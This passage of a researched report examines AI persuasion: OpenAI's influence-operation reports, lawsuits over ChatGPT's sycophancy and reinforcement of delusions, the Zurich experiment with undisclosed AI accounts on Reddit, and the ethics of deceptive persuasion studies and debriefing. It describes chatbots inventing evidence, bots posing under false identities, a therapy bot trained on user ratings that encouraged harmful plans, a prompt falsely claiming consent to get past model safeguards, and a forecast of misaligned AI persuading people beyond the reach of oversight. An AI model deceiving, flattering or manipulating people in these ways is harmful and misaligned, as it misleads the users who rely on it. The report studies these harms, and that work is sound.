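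These reports are good evidence of what the operators did, because OpenAI could read their requests and match the text to published posts, but they are poor evidence of persuasion. Views and reposts show that a message reached people, not that anyone believed it, and nobody knows how well the same campaigns would have done without ChatGPT. OpenAI itself writes that the October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Its reports also cover only the groups it caught, and it has no record of what propagandists do with models they download and run on their own computers.

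The campaigns also made little use of the method tested in most of the laboratory experiments, in which a chatbot talked with one person at a time and answered that person's objections. They sent the same message to many people instead.

### Lawsuits over delusions

A series of American lawsuits concerns conversations of that second kind. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in separate state courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the attorneys general allege that ChatGPT encouraged paranoia and delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and promoted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also cite its sycophancy (its tendency to flatter and agree) and its imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged.

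These remain allegations. OpenAI responded that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida had already sued in June, and four private plaintiffs sued on the same day as the eight states. California sued in November, according to the Associated Press' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

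Training experiments make part of this account plausible. The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings learned to encourage the harmful plans of the few users who rewarded it for doing so. This shows that training on users' ratings can produce such behaviour, but not that it did so in ChatGPT.

A transcript could establish that ChatGPT endorsed someone's delusion, but it would be much harder to establish that ChatGPT caused the delusion or made it worse. People who are becoming delusional may spend more time with a chatbot because of their illness, and a product with so many users will inevitably have some who fall ill for unrelated reasons. Plaintiffs also choose their strongest cases, so the lawsuits are weak evidence of how common such conversations are. The eight lawsuits are not independent findings either, because the plaintiffs share lawyers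 and their complaints contain large identical passages.

The courts may not settle the question either. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about the safety of its products. That would be deception by the company rather than by the chatbot, and a court might rule on it without deciding what caused any particular person's delusion. The lawsuits could still help researchers if they make internal records public.

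### Whether laboratory persuasion becomes real influence

The contrast between large effects in experiments and modest ones in OpenAI's reports fits an argument by Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that chatbots can change minds in experiments, but he thinks reaching people is harder. Researchers pay participants to talk to a chatbot, whereas a campaigner has to get people's attention first. Simon expects such bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, whether people use it for good or ill.

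One of the figures he cites supports him more than it might seem. Zhongren Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter with a language model costs between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. A short conversation with a chatbot costs very little to run, so most of the $48 to $75 is presumably the cost of finding people and getting them to talk.

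There are several reasons to doubt that attention will remain such an obstacle. The most immediate is that people already choose to use chatbots. *Believe Me*, a commentary on experiments with 6,923 people, is less concerned about chatbots that change our minds through debate than about whether the systems people rely on for information will be honest or serve someone else's agenda. A company slanting its own chatbot's answers would not need to buy anyone's attention.

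*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* imagines future AI systems that influence a person's allies and social media as well as the person, and so shape nearly everything that person sees. Debate between rival systems might not help, since one system might not be in a position to catch the other's lies. This forecast is about systems much more powerful than today's, so current influence campaigns offer little evidence for or against it.

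Whether the effects last is also open to interpretation. The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* stresses that changes of attitude can persist for weeks. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, roughly 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. That is a steep decline for anyone hoping to change society's views permanently, but the effect might last long enough for a campaign that can reach voters in the week before an election.

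Simon's argument is strongest for outsiders who have to reach strangers, like the Iranian operators whose comments hardly anyone read, and weaker for anyone who controls a chatbot that people already consult. In a second article, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon argues that AI is unlikely to swing elections soon but may gradually erode trust in institutions. An experiment that measures changes in belief about one issue would not detect that erosion.

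### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to find out whether persuasion by AI works on people who don't know they are in a study. They chose ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly 4 million members where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Because posters had asked for counterarguments, the researchers didn't have to work to get their attention. If a reply changes a poster's mind, even partly, the poster awards its writer a "delta".

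The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025. *Can AI Change Your View?*, an unsigned summary by the researchers, describes how it worked:

1. A language model screened out new posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three types of reply.
3. Language models wrote 16 drafts, and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament.
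4. A researcher checked that the comments were not harmful or unethical, and a semi-automated account posted them, usually after about 15 minutes.

For a generic reply, the models received only the post. For a personalised reply, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. Both types came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. "Community-aligned" replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on past comments that earned deltas.

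None of the replies disclosed that an AI had written them, and some claimed a false identity. The forum's moderators, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, said the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

The researchers also gave false information to a model. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the prompt for guessing people's characteristics, which stated that the users had given informed consent and donated their data, "so do not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns". The users had neither consented nor donated their data. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, interpret the false statement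 as a way to get around the models' safeguards, and it has no other obvious purpose.

The accounts replied to 1,061 posts. The researchers excluded every post that had since disappeared from the forum, which left 478. The table shows how often the replies to these posts earned a delta.

| Type of reply | Earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
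| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The researchers also compared the AI with individual members who had commented at least 30 times in the previous year. The AI's personalised replies did better than about 99% of them.

Profiling people, the most intrusive part of the experiment, made no detectable difference. Personalised replies earned deltas only 1.2 percentage points more often than generic ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also found, in much larger studies, that personal information added very little.

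### How much the Reddit results can support

The setting removed several doubts that laboratory studies raise. Nobody had paid these people to read the replies or asked them to move a slider, so they weren't trying to please an experimenter. They were discussing opinions they had chosen to post, and they awarded deltas on their own initiative. But people who join a forum called ChangeMyView are unusually willing to reconsider, and the forum encourages them to say when they have changed their minds, so the results may not apply to someone who comes across the same argument elsewhere. A delta also doesn't show how far a person's view moved or whether it moved back the next day.

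The comparison with human commenters is less secure than the comparison between the three types of AI reply, because the researchers assigned posts at random to a type of AI reply but not to a human or an AI. Human members choose which posts to answer and may write quickly, whereas each AI reply had been chosen over 15 other drafts. The researchers report that the AI's advantage was consistent across topics and remained after they adjusted for how quickly it replied. Other differences between the posts or the commenters may still explain some of the advantage.

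Deleted posts are a bigger problem. The researchers lost 583 of their 1,061 posts, or 55%, and the posts that survive may not be typical. Someone who never meant to reconsider might be more likely to abandon and delete a post, for example, and leaving such people out would make the replies look more persuasive. Suppose, as an extreme case, that none of the replies to deleted posts had persuaded anyone, and that deletions were spread evenly across the three groups. The success rate of the personalised replies would then be

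0.180 × (478 / 1,061) ≈ 0.081

or about 8%. The generic replies would come to 7.6% and the community-aligned ones to 4.1%. All three would still exceed the human rate of 2.7%, but the largest advantage would shrink from more than six times to about three. The human rate might fall as well if the researchers calculated it in the same way. So deleted posts probably don't explain the whole result, though they leave its size very uncertain.

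Undetected bots add to the uncertainty. Alpert and Adams point out that Reddit now hosts so much AI-generated content that the researchers may have been measuring how well language models persuade other language models. Some posters who awarded deltas could have been bots. So could some of the supposedly human commenters, and if those bots were persuasive, the true human rate would be even lower and the AI's advantage larger. The researchers had no way to identify the bots, so the direction of the error is unknown.

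The researchers write that forum members never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. Readers may have failed to recognise the writing as AI, but the website's defences caught most of the accounts. Ho reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that 21 of the 34 original accounts were shadow-banned within two weeks, which means that other members could no longer see their comments. The other 13 were not banned.

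The invented identities also make the results hard to interpret. A reader might give more weight to an argument about sexual violence from someone who claims to have experienced it. The researchers did not vary the identities separately from the arguments, so nobody can tell how much of the success came from the false identities rather than good reasoning.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether AI can persuade people of false conclusions. The accounts argued against whatever view a person had posted, and many such views concern questions with no right answer. The researchers illustrate the forum with a post proposing higher pay for teachers of subjects that are hard to staff. They did not report whether people who awarded a delta had moved towards the truth or away from it. The experiment mainly tested persuasion by a concealed AI. The deception was about who was speaking,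 so a person could have been deceived and still reached a sensible conclusion about teachers' pay.

### What happened afterwards

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment after it ended, as they had planned. In late April 2025, the moderators informed the forum's members. The moderators said that the researchers had not contacted them beforehand and that they would have refused permission if asked. They also complained to the University of Zurich and asked it to prevent publication, arguing that a paper would encourage others to experiment on communities without consent.

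The university's ethics commission had by then investigated and given the principal investigator a formal warning. It declined to block publication, saying it had no power to do so. It considered the project's insights important and its risks, such as trauma, minimal.

Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts and said it was sending formal legal demands to the university and the researchers.

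Within days, the university announced that the researchers had decided not to publish. According to 404 Media, it also said that its ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" before the experiment and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not legally binding, and the researchers broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI content and told the posters nothing beforehand. The university said it would introduce stricter reviews and consult online communities before future experiments.

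The researchers say the committee reviewed and approved their approach and acknowledged that prior consent was impractical. But Alpert and Adams say the approval covered arguments based on values, and that the researchers later switched to personalised replies without asking the committee again.

### The researchers' defence and their critics

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but defended the experiment. They argued mainly that only an experiment on unsuspecting people could show how a real manipulator's targets would react, because people who have agreed to take part in a study know that someone may try to persuade them. They considered the question important enough to justify breaking the rules. They added that members of this forum ask for arguments against their views, that a person had checked every comment, and that 10 to 15 comments a day were negligible among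 the forum's 7,000 daily posts.

Critics have contrasted the experiment with OpenAI's tests on old threads from the same forum, which deceived no one. But the researchers' central argument is serious, because those tests can't show whether the person who wrote a post would have changed their mind, and the Zurich design could, at least in principle. However, more than half of the posts were missing and there was no way to identify bots, so the experiment showed less about this than the researchers' defence requires.

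Their point about the small number of comments is weaker. It shows that the experiment did not swamp the forum, but it makes no difference to someone who confided in a counsellor who didn't exist. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" and rejected the idea that manipulating people without consent is low-risk. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University was more concerned about the forum itself, which depends on members believing that they are talking to other people. Losing that belief would also harm members who never saw one of the comments.

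Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, told Ho that the experiment had left him feeling violated. He had come to the forum to get away from the hostility of other social media. But he thought the researchers were well-meaning and right about the dangers of AI, and he hoped the episode would lead to better ways of protecting human conversation online.

Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, accepts that researchers can sometimes go without prior consent if the risk is low and no other method would answer an important question. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, she says that the trauma therapist persona probably made this study more than low-risk, since people don't usually discuss traumatic events in everyday life. She admits that she might not have foreseen such personas if she had been on the committee. But she would have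 required a debriefing that let participants withdraw their data, and she would have required the moderators' permission, just as researchers working in a school need permission from its administration. The moderators say they would have refused, so requiring their permission would have stopped the experiment.

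## Why experiments that mislead people are hard to justify

Asking permission would have protected the forum's members but also changed how they read the comments. Every experiment on false persuasion involves some version of this conflict, even when the participants are volunteers and the researchers correct them the same day.

### How a study's value and its harm rise together

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot could talk patients out of taking a prescribed medicine. They could begin with an imaginary supplement, as Akbulut and colleagues did, which is nearly harmless because nobody can buy the product afterwards. They would learn more by making false claims about a real supplement, and more still by making them about a medicine that some participants take. To learn whether anyone stopped taking it, they would have to recruit patients and wait weeks before correcting the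 false claims. Each change makes the study better at measuring the danger but also puts participants at greater risk.

Corrections reduce the harm, but some people may not accept them. Imagine that 500 people hear the false claim, the chatbot convinces 20% of them, and the correction fails for 5% of those it convinced. The number who go home misled is

500 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 5

Five people with a wrong idea about an imaginary supplement come to almost no harm, but they could be in serious danger if the false claim instead leads them to stop taking their blood pressure tablets. If the chatbot convinces 60% of people, the number rises to 15. The researchers don't know these percentages in advance, and they are running the experiment to find out how many people the chatbot convinces.

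Telling participants everything beforehand would let them refuse or watch for lies, but they might then resist arguments that would persuade them in ordinary life. This resistance may be weaker than researchers fear. GPT-4o persuaded people in the conspiracy experiments even though they had read that some information might be inaccurate, and a warning did little to reduce the effect of the bookselling chatbot that Salvi and colleagues tested. Chatbots seem able to persuade people strongly despite a general warning, but might not after a specific one, such as "this chatbot will invent evidence about chemtrails".

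### Rules for deceiving research participants

American research ethics rests largely on the Belmont Report, written by a national commission. The US Department of Health and Human Services publishes the full text as *Read the Belmont Report*. The report sets out three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves, with adequate information, and protecting those who are less able to do so. Beneficence means avoiding harm and achieving the best possible balance of benefits over harms. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from it. One of the commission's examples of injustice was the Tuskegee study, in which researchers withheld effective treatment from poor black men to keep observing untreated syphilis.

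The commission accepted that telling participants everything can ruin a study. It allowed researchers to withhold information only if:

- this is truly necessary for the goals of the research;
- the undisclosed risks to participants are no more than minimal;
- there is an adequate plan for debriefing participants, where appropriate, and for sharing the results with them.

Researchers must also distinguish disclosures that would invalidate the study from those that would merely inconvenience them, and they must answer direct questions about the research truthfully. Suppose a participant asks a chatbot that has been instructed to lie whether the researchers told it which side to take. A truthful answer would reveal the deception, and a false one would arguably break the rule about direct questions.

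The Common Rule turns these principles into regulations. According to HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), it applies to research on people that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. It defines minimal risk as harm or discomfort no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations and tests. This standard is hard to apply to persuasion because people ordinarily encounter a lot of misinformation. If chatbots that mislead their users became common, an experiment that misleads people would look less risky by comparison, even though it would affect its participants just as much.

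One of the two main ways a deceptive study can satisfy the Common Rule is for the review board to approve a consent form that leaves something out. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* gives the conditions: the risk must be minimal, the omission must not harm participants' rights or welfare, the study could not practicably be done without it, and participants should receive the missing information afterwards whenever possible. The University of North Carolina's *Research Involving Deception or Withholding of Information* adds that a board cannot approve deception about anything that would probably affect someone's decision to take part. This rules out much of what researchers would most like to test, since people would presumably want to know beforehand that a chatbot would argue against their medicine.

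The other way is an exemption for "benign behavioral interventions", which are brief, harmless and painless procedures with adults, such as solving puzzles or playing an online game. The regulation, reproduced in Oregon State University's *Benign Behavioral Interventions*, allows deception about the nature or purposes of the research only if people agree in advance to be unaware of them or misled about them. If the consent form does not mention the deception, UNC requires expedited review, the level between exemption and review by the full board.

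HHS (2017) published guidance from an advisory committee on the limits of this exemption. A study would qualify if restaurant customers agreed to fill in a survey, knowing that the researchers would explain some aspects of the study only at the end, and the researchers then randomly assigned them one of two common tipping policies. But a study in which a fake date rejects students on a simulated dating app would not qualify, even if the students had agreed to some deception, because many would feel humiliated.

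The exemption's clause about deception fits persuasion experiments poorly because it concerns false beliefs about the study, whereas a chatbot that argues that chemtrails are real causes a false belief about the world. Researchers could be open about their purpose and still leave participants misinformed. The requirement that the procedure be harmless matters more for these experiments, and a review board can't judge whether they are harmless without knowing how well the debriefing works.

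The American Psychological Association's standard, which Oregon State University recommends to researchers as a model, allows deception only if a study has significant prospective value and there is no feasible alternative without deception. Psychologists may not deceive people about research that could reasonably be expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can, no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data. Researchers running a study with a long follow-up could therefore wait weeks to explain the deception, but the university advises shorter delays when the risks are greater.

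Companies that supply research participants add further rules. Prolific's *Can I run studies that deceive participants?* tells researchers to recruit only people who have said they would be comfortable with deceptive studies. Participants can't see that a study has used this filter, so it doesn't put them on guard. But a general "yes", perhaps given months earlier, is weak consent to a particular lie. Someone who had in mind a harmless trick about the purpose of a marketing survey may not have expected false medical advice. The filter could also skew the results if people who don't mind deception are easier or harder to persuade than others.

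### How three research teams handled consent

A single exemption from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) covered all four experiments by Costello and colleagues. Participants knew that they were talking to an AI, and the warning told them more than people learn in many deceptive studies. But any chatbot "might not be accurate", and the phrase is a mild description of one that was allowed to invent evidence.

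The warning also became less adequate as the models changed. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in conspiracy theories by 16 to 23 points, compared with about 12 for the standard GPT-4o. When these three models argued for a theory, 41% to 89% of their checked claims were false, compared with 23% for GPT-4o. Researchers who repeat an approved design with a newer model may expose people to considerably more deception than they did the first time.

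Shen and colleagues handled their study of hidden incentives as "authorized deception", with approval from a review board. Participants consented to the procedures but learned about the hidden incentive only at the end. To limit the risk, the researchers avoided extreme subjects such as illegal acts and self-harm. Even so, one of the questions participants could choose was "I feel lonely and like I have no one to talk to", and the harmful incentive paired with it was to make people more dependent on the chatbot. Someone who picked that question may well have been lonely, so a scenario that would be mild for most people may not have been mild for them.

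Akbulut and colleagues invented platforms and non-profits, misleading people about the study itself as well as the chatbot's goal. The Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee, an internal Google DeepMind board chaired by independent academics, supervised the work.

Google has a conflict of interest. It employs the researchers, sells the model they tested, and uses the results to decide whether the model needs extra protection. It might prefer a board that approves studies quickly, or experiments too mild to produce alarming results. It also has a reason to be careful, since a scandal like the one in Zurich would harm the company. Independent chairs help, because an academic with a job elsewhere can refuse a study without risking their career. How much they help depends on who can appoint and remove them, whether the other members can outvote them, and whether a refusal is final.

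University boards have a similar problem, since universities also want their researchers to succeed, and the Zurich committee's advice was not binding. However, a university that takes federal money for a study has to follow the Common Rule, while a company that pays for its own research may not have to. DeepMind's board may therefore offer more protection than American law requires. But a company can weaken or abolish a board it set up voluntarily. Publishing the board's decisions, including its refusals, would help outsiders judge whether it has real power.

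### The moral arguments

Deceiving people takes away a decision that belongs to them. In *Informed consent is central to research ethics*, Trott describes a reasonable answer to this objection for ordinary psychology experiments, which is that participants can consent to a study's risks without knowing its purpose. Someone who takes a memory test without knowing that it is about background noise loses very little. This answer works less well for persuasion, because the false belief is the main risk. A consent form that omits what the chatbot will argue leaves out part of what people need to judge that risk.

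People can sensibly agree to be misled within limits, though, as poker players do. In *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research*, Ruohonen, Koskinen and colleagues (2025) discuss the view that manipulation is ethical when someone has knowingly agreed to it, for example to stop smoking. They doubt that people understand algorithmic manipulation well enough for their consent to be fully informed. They also point out that organisations sometimes try to trick their own staff to make them more alert to real attacks. This only partly supports persuasion experiments, because the staff learn to protect themselves, while most of the benefit of a persuasion study goes to people other than its participants.

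Benefit to others is the best reason for doing these studies. People already use chatbots that may mislead them, without a consent form or a correction afterwards. A few thousand volunteers, misled for several minutes and then corrected, could help protect a far larger number. Tests on simulated users could not have established, for example, that an instruction to use accurate arguments makes GPT-4o less able to talk people into conspiracy theories. The Belmont Report says that the interests of others can sometimes be enough to justify a risk to participants, as long as the researchers protect participants' rights. But it gives such risks special weight, and it cites the physiologist Claude Bernard's view that it is wrong to injure one person, whatever the benefit to others.

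Trott finds a tension in this defence. The Reddit researchers considered AI persuasion harmful enough to justify breaking the rules, yet they said that their own persuasive AI had done little harm. A fairly good reply is that the two harms differ in scale. Akbulut and colleagues note that a small harm to each person may add up to a large one across society, and misleading a thousand people for ten minutes is much less serious than misleading millions for years. However, this reply works only if the people misled are corrected promptly, and the people on Reddit were not.

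Trott also rejects the excuse that such deception already happens online, because strangers lying on the internet does not entitle scientists to do the same. He accepts that a realistic version of the experiment would be very hard to run with consent, but this doesn't make the experiment worth running. He thinks researchers have to show in detail why the benefits outweigh the harms, and allows that they sometimes could.

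Researchers also have a duty not to leave people worse off. In their first three experiments, Costello and colleagues did not correct people who had heard the case against a conspiracy theory, although in the first experiment almost 12% of the checked claims in those conversations were false. These people mostly ended up with more accurate views of their theory, but some probably also picked up invented facts. In the fourth experiment, both groups received the correction.

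Participants can still be worse off after their false beliefs are corrected. Oregon State University warns that they may feel ashamed or manipulated, or learn something about themselves that they would have preferred not to know. Some participants could be unpleasantly surprised to discover that a machine talked them into a conspiracy theory in six minutes, though others might find it a useful lesson.

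The university also warns that deception can make people distrust research in general. This is a particular problem for persuasion studies, because researchers mislead participants and then ask them to believe a correction. Participants who conclude that nothing in a study is reliable may reject the correction too. Some added distrust of chatbots could be healthy, but only if people become better at telling good information from bad and don't start rejecting accurate information, such as sound medical advice.

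The hardest objection to answer concerns method as well as ethics. A study mild enough for a board to approve may reveal too little about serious harm to justify even a small deception. Studies that use one-dollar bets or imaginary supplements are open to this criticism if they aim to estimate how many people a chatbot could ruin financially or make ill.

Mild studies can be more useful for comparisons. They can show that one model refuses to mislead people while another complies, or that a particular instruction makes a chatbot less misleading. These differences are more likely to hold in serious cases than the exact size of a change in belief. Deception is therefore easiest to justify when researchers are testing a safeguard, and harder when they only want to show again that a chatbot can change people's minds.

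What participants find acceptable should carry some weight. Prolific's filter is a crude poll of this, since it records whether people are comfortable with deception in general, not which kinds they would accept. The share of people who withdraw their data after the debriefing would be a better guide, because by then they know what the researchers did. Even this would probably understate people's objections, as some who were annoyed would just take their payment and leave.

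### A false health claim before a review board

Researchers might propose a study in which 1,000 adults talk to a chatbot. With half of them, the chatbot would falsely argue that garlic capsules can replace prescribed blood pressure tablets. With the other half, it would discuss an unrelated subject. The researchers would tell participants that they were testing a new health assistant. After a month, they would ask what participants believed and whether they had changed their treatment, and only then correct the false claim.

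A review board would first ask whether the study needs people at all. The researchers could reasonably answer that it does, because simulated users could show how readily the model makes the claim but not how many people would believe it. The cover story is harder to defend. The researchers could warn participants that the chatbot may give false health information. Since the conspiracy experiments suggest that a chatbot can still persuade people after this kind of warning, leaving it out looks like a matter of convenience.

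The board would then consider that someone might stop taking their tablets, which is clearly more than a minimal risk. That rules out both the exemption and an altered consent form, whatever the scientific benefit. If the Food and Drug Administration regulated the research, the researchers could not use deception to alter consent anyway, according to UNC. Leaving out people with high blood pressure would remove the most immediate danger, but a participant might still pass the advice on to a parent who has the condition.

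The timing of the correction is less straightforward. The conversation would take about ten minutes, and HHS's advisory committee says that data collection can continue long after a brief intervention. Read literally, this allows a survey a month later, but waiting until then to correct participants would leave them misinformed for the whole month, which a board could hardly call harmless. The researchers could instead correct people immediately and use the later survey to check whether the correction had lasted.

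Participants who leave the study early also need a correction. Prolific suggests showing the debriefing immediately after the deceptive part or sending it in a later message. The board would ask about privacy too, since people who discuss blood pressure may mention their diagnoses. It would also want the researchers to let participants withdraw their data.

A plan that met these objections might look like this:

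| Original plan | Plan after review | What the study can no longer show |
|---|---|---|
| Garlic can replace blood pressure tablets | An imaginary herb improves concentration | Whether people would give up an effective treatment |
| Open to patients | Only healthy adults | How patients respond |
| "Test of a new health assistant" | Warning that the chatbot may give false information | How people respond without a warning |
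| Correction after a month | Correction in the same session | How long an uncorrected belief lasts |
| Asks what people did about their treatment | Asks whether they would try the herb | Whether the belief changes real behaviour |

The new plan might well qualify for an exemption, and it resembles DeepMind's health studies. The changes are each reasonable, but together they replace the original question with a much less important one.

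### What ethical limits leave unmeasured

The biggest gap concerns vulnerable people. Ethics boards are unlikely to let researchers test a manipulative chatbot on people with delusions or suicidal thoughts, like those in the lawsuits against OpenAI. Akbulut and colleagues list mental health, companionship and romance among possible subjects for future work. Results from healthy adults who chat about investment funds are weak evidence about any of these.

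The principle of justice supports excluding vulnerable people, because researchers have often chosen subjects who were easy to find and unlikely to refuse. But excluding them also leaves companies with less evidence about how to make chatbots safe for them. The Belmont Report does allow research on heavily burdened groups when the research directly concerns their condition. A study of whether a safer chatbot helps people with delusions would be much easier to defend than a study of whether a harmful one makes them worse.

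Shen and colleagues also avoided high-stakes decisions, and they acknowledge that this may have led them to underestimate manipulation in more serious settings. They may instead have overestimated it, because people may think harder about their own savings or medicine than about a hypothetical choice. Without data from serious decisions, it is difficult to say which effect is larger.

Fraud is also hard to study because Prolific forbids studies from even pretending to collect personal data, such as identity documents, whether or not the researchers can see what people enter. The rule is sensible, but it stops researchers from using the service to test whether a chatbot could persuade people to give their details to a convincing fake bank.

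Public behaviour is another gap. Costello and colleagues used mock social media posts because they did not want participants to spread conspiracy theories. They cite evidence that people's stated willingness to share something helps predict what they actually share. That evidence helps, but it doesn't show what happens when a friend replies to a post, agrees with it and passes it on.

Researchers who quickly correct a falsehood also can't measure its lasting effects, and long campaigns of persuasion are difficult to study. HHS's committee limits an exempt intervention to a few hours on a single day, so the exemption can't cover a study of a companion chatbot that tries to persuade someone over months.

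Researchers can learn something about how long persuasion lasts by starting with people who are already misinformed. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) could follow conspiracy believers for two months because their chatbot had argued against the conspiracy theories. Hackenburg and colleagues could wait a month after their political conversations, partly because many of the issues had no clearly right answer. But a false belief about a medicine might fade faster than a political opinion if a doctor contradicted it, or last longer if the subject never came up again.

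## Whether debriefing undoes the false belief

Most of the case for these experiments depends on researchers being able to remove the false belief before the participant leaves. If they can, how long it would otherwise last matters less. Review boards usually require a debriefing after deception, but researchers can meet that requirement with a paragraph of text that may not change anyone's mind.

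Debriefing can involve disclosure (telling people that the study misled them) and correction (telling them what is true). Someone who learns that researchers instructed a chatbot to argue for chemtrails has good reason to doubt its evidence, but still doesn't know what the white trails behind aircraft are.

The bookselling experiment gives some idea of the effect of disclosure alone. Most people who had chosen to keep their book still kept it after learning which books were sponsored, and Salvi and colleagues found much the same reaction among those who had seen "Sponsored" labels throughout. Keeping the book may have been sensible, since a sponsored book can still be good. Correcting a false claim is different, because people need something to replace it with. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Debunking study suggests ways to counter misinformation and correct 'fake news'* (2017), which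 summarises a meta-analysis of laboratory studies, recommends a detailed counter-message with new information over simply telling people they are wrong.

### A second chatbot that corrects the first

Costello and colleagues used both disclosure and correction. First, participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and had to affirm that they understood they had probably seen false claims. They then began a new conversation with GPT-4o, which had the full transcript of the first conversation, including the persuader's secret instructions, and was assigned to identify and rebut each false claim. Afterwards, participants rated their belief a third time.

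The debriefing more than reversed the average rise in belief. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment, ending 5.8 points below its starting level, and by 15.4 points in the second, ending 3.2 points below. The chemtrail participant's belief, which had risen from 49 to 99, fell to 10 after the second chatbot explained that the trails were condensation.

This doesn't prove that the first conversation had no lasting effect. People who heard only the case against their theory finished about 12 points below their starting level in the first experiment and 13 below in the second. Those who heard the case for it and then the correction finished roughly 6 and 10 points higher than that, respectively. Some of the false belief may have survived, hidden by the new information in the correction. Or the corrective conversation may have been a weaker argument against the theory, because it dealt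 with particular claims instead of making the best overall case. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, since nobody had the corrective conversation without first hearing the falsehoods. They also can't show how much effect the written disclosure had, because participants didn't rate their belief again until after both stages.

Participants gave the third rating right after the correction, when they were unlikely to have forgotten it. Some may also have lowered their rating because they had just affirmed that the chatbot had probably given them false claims. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that participants in online experiments seldom adjust their answers to suit the researchers, but this is less reassuring after a debriefing, in which the researchers more or less tell participants the right answer.

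The results also don't show how the debriefing affected people's trust in AI, because they rated it only beforehand. They may have trusted chatbots less after learning what the first one had done, or concluded that chatbots are reliable after all because the second one corrected the first.

### A debriefing with a quiz

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind debriefed participants with a video, a text and a compulsory quiz. A quiz tests attention better than a statement that people can click past. But the researchers last measured beliefs before the debriefing, so their results don't show how much of the change in belief it reversed.

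Disclosure alone is probably enough for the invented supplements, but debriefing is harder in the policy studies, which used real policies such as work requirements for Medicaid (American public health insurance for people with low incomes) and police use of live facial recognition. Whether to support these policies has no correct answer that a debriefing could restore. The researchers could tell participants that the chatbot had argued for one side, but not what each of them would have thought without it.

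Understanding a debriefing also doesn't guarantee that the effects of the deception end. In *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You*, people played an online ball-tossing game with what they thought were other players, and the computer stopped throwing the ball to some of them. All participants later confirmed that they fully understood the other players were a computer script. In a dissertation on experiments of this kind, Miketta reports that the same type of debriefing did not repair the players' mood, and that the unwanted effects lasted for several hours. This evidence concerns mood rather than belief, but debriefing might also fail to repair the mood of people who feel foolish after a chatbot has fooled them.

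### Why beliefs can outlive their evidence

Psychologists have known for half a century that people may keep an impression after losing the evidence for it. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) described two experiments with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. According to a later summary by Anderson, Lepper and Ross, participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of social sensitivity. The researchers had decided in advance, at random, whether each participant would hear that she had done well or badly.

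After participants were told that the scores were fake, those who had "succeeded" still tended to think they were better at the task than those who had "failed". Observers who had watched both the test and the debriefing also kept their false impressions. A longer "process" debriefing, which explained how such impressions can persist, mostly removed the effect.

One likely reason is that people supply their own evidence. A student who hears that she is good at reading people may remember occasions when she guessed a friend's mood, and she still has those memories after learning that the score was fake. Conversations with a chatbot encourage this. The chemtrail participant added the idea that the spraying "looks like it affects more than behavior". A correction that rebuts only the chatbot's claims could leave such evidence unchallenged.

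People may also accept a correction but keep reasoning from the falsehood, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Unringing the bell*, give the example of readers who still blame arson for a fire in a fictional news report after a correction has withdrawn that explanation. The title of Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek's (2023) replication of a classic experiment describes the effect: *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*. A single slider could easily fail to capture this, because someone might rate the chemtrail theory at 10 and still feel uneasy about rainwater.

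### Trials of debriefing after misinformation

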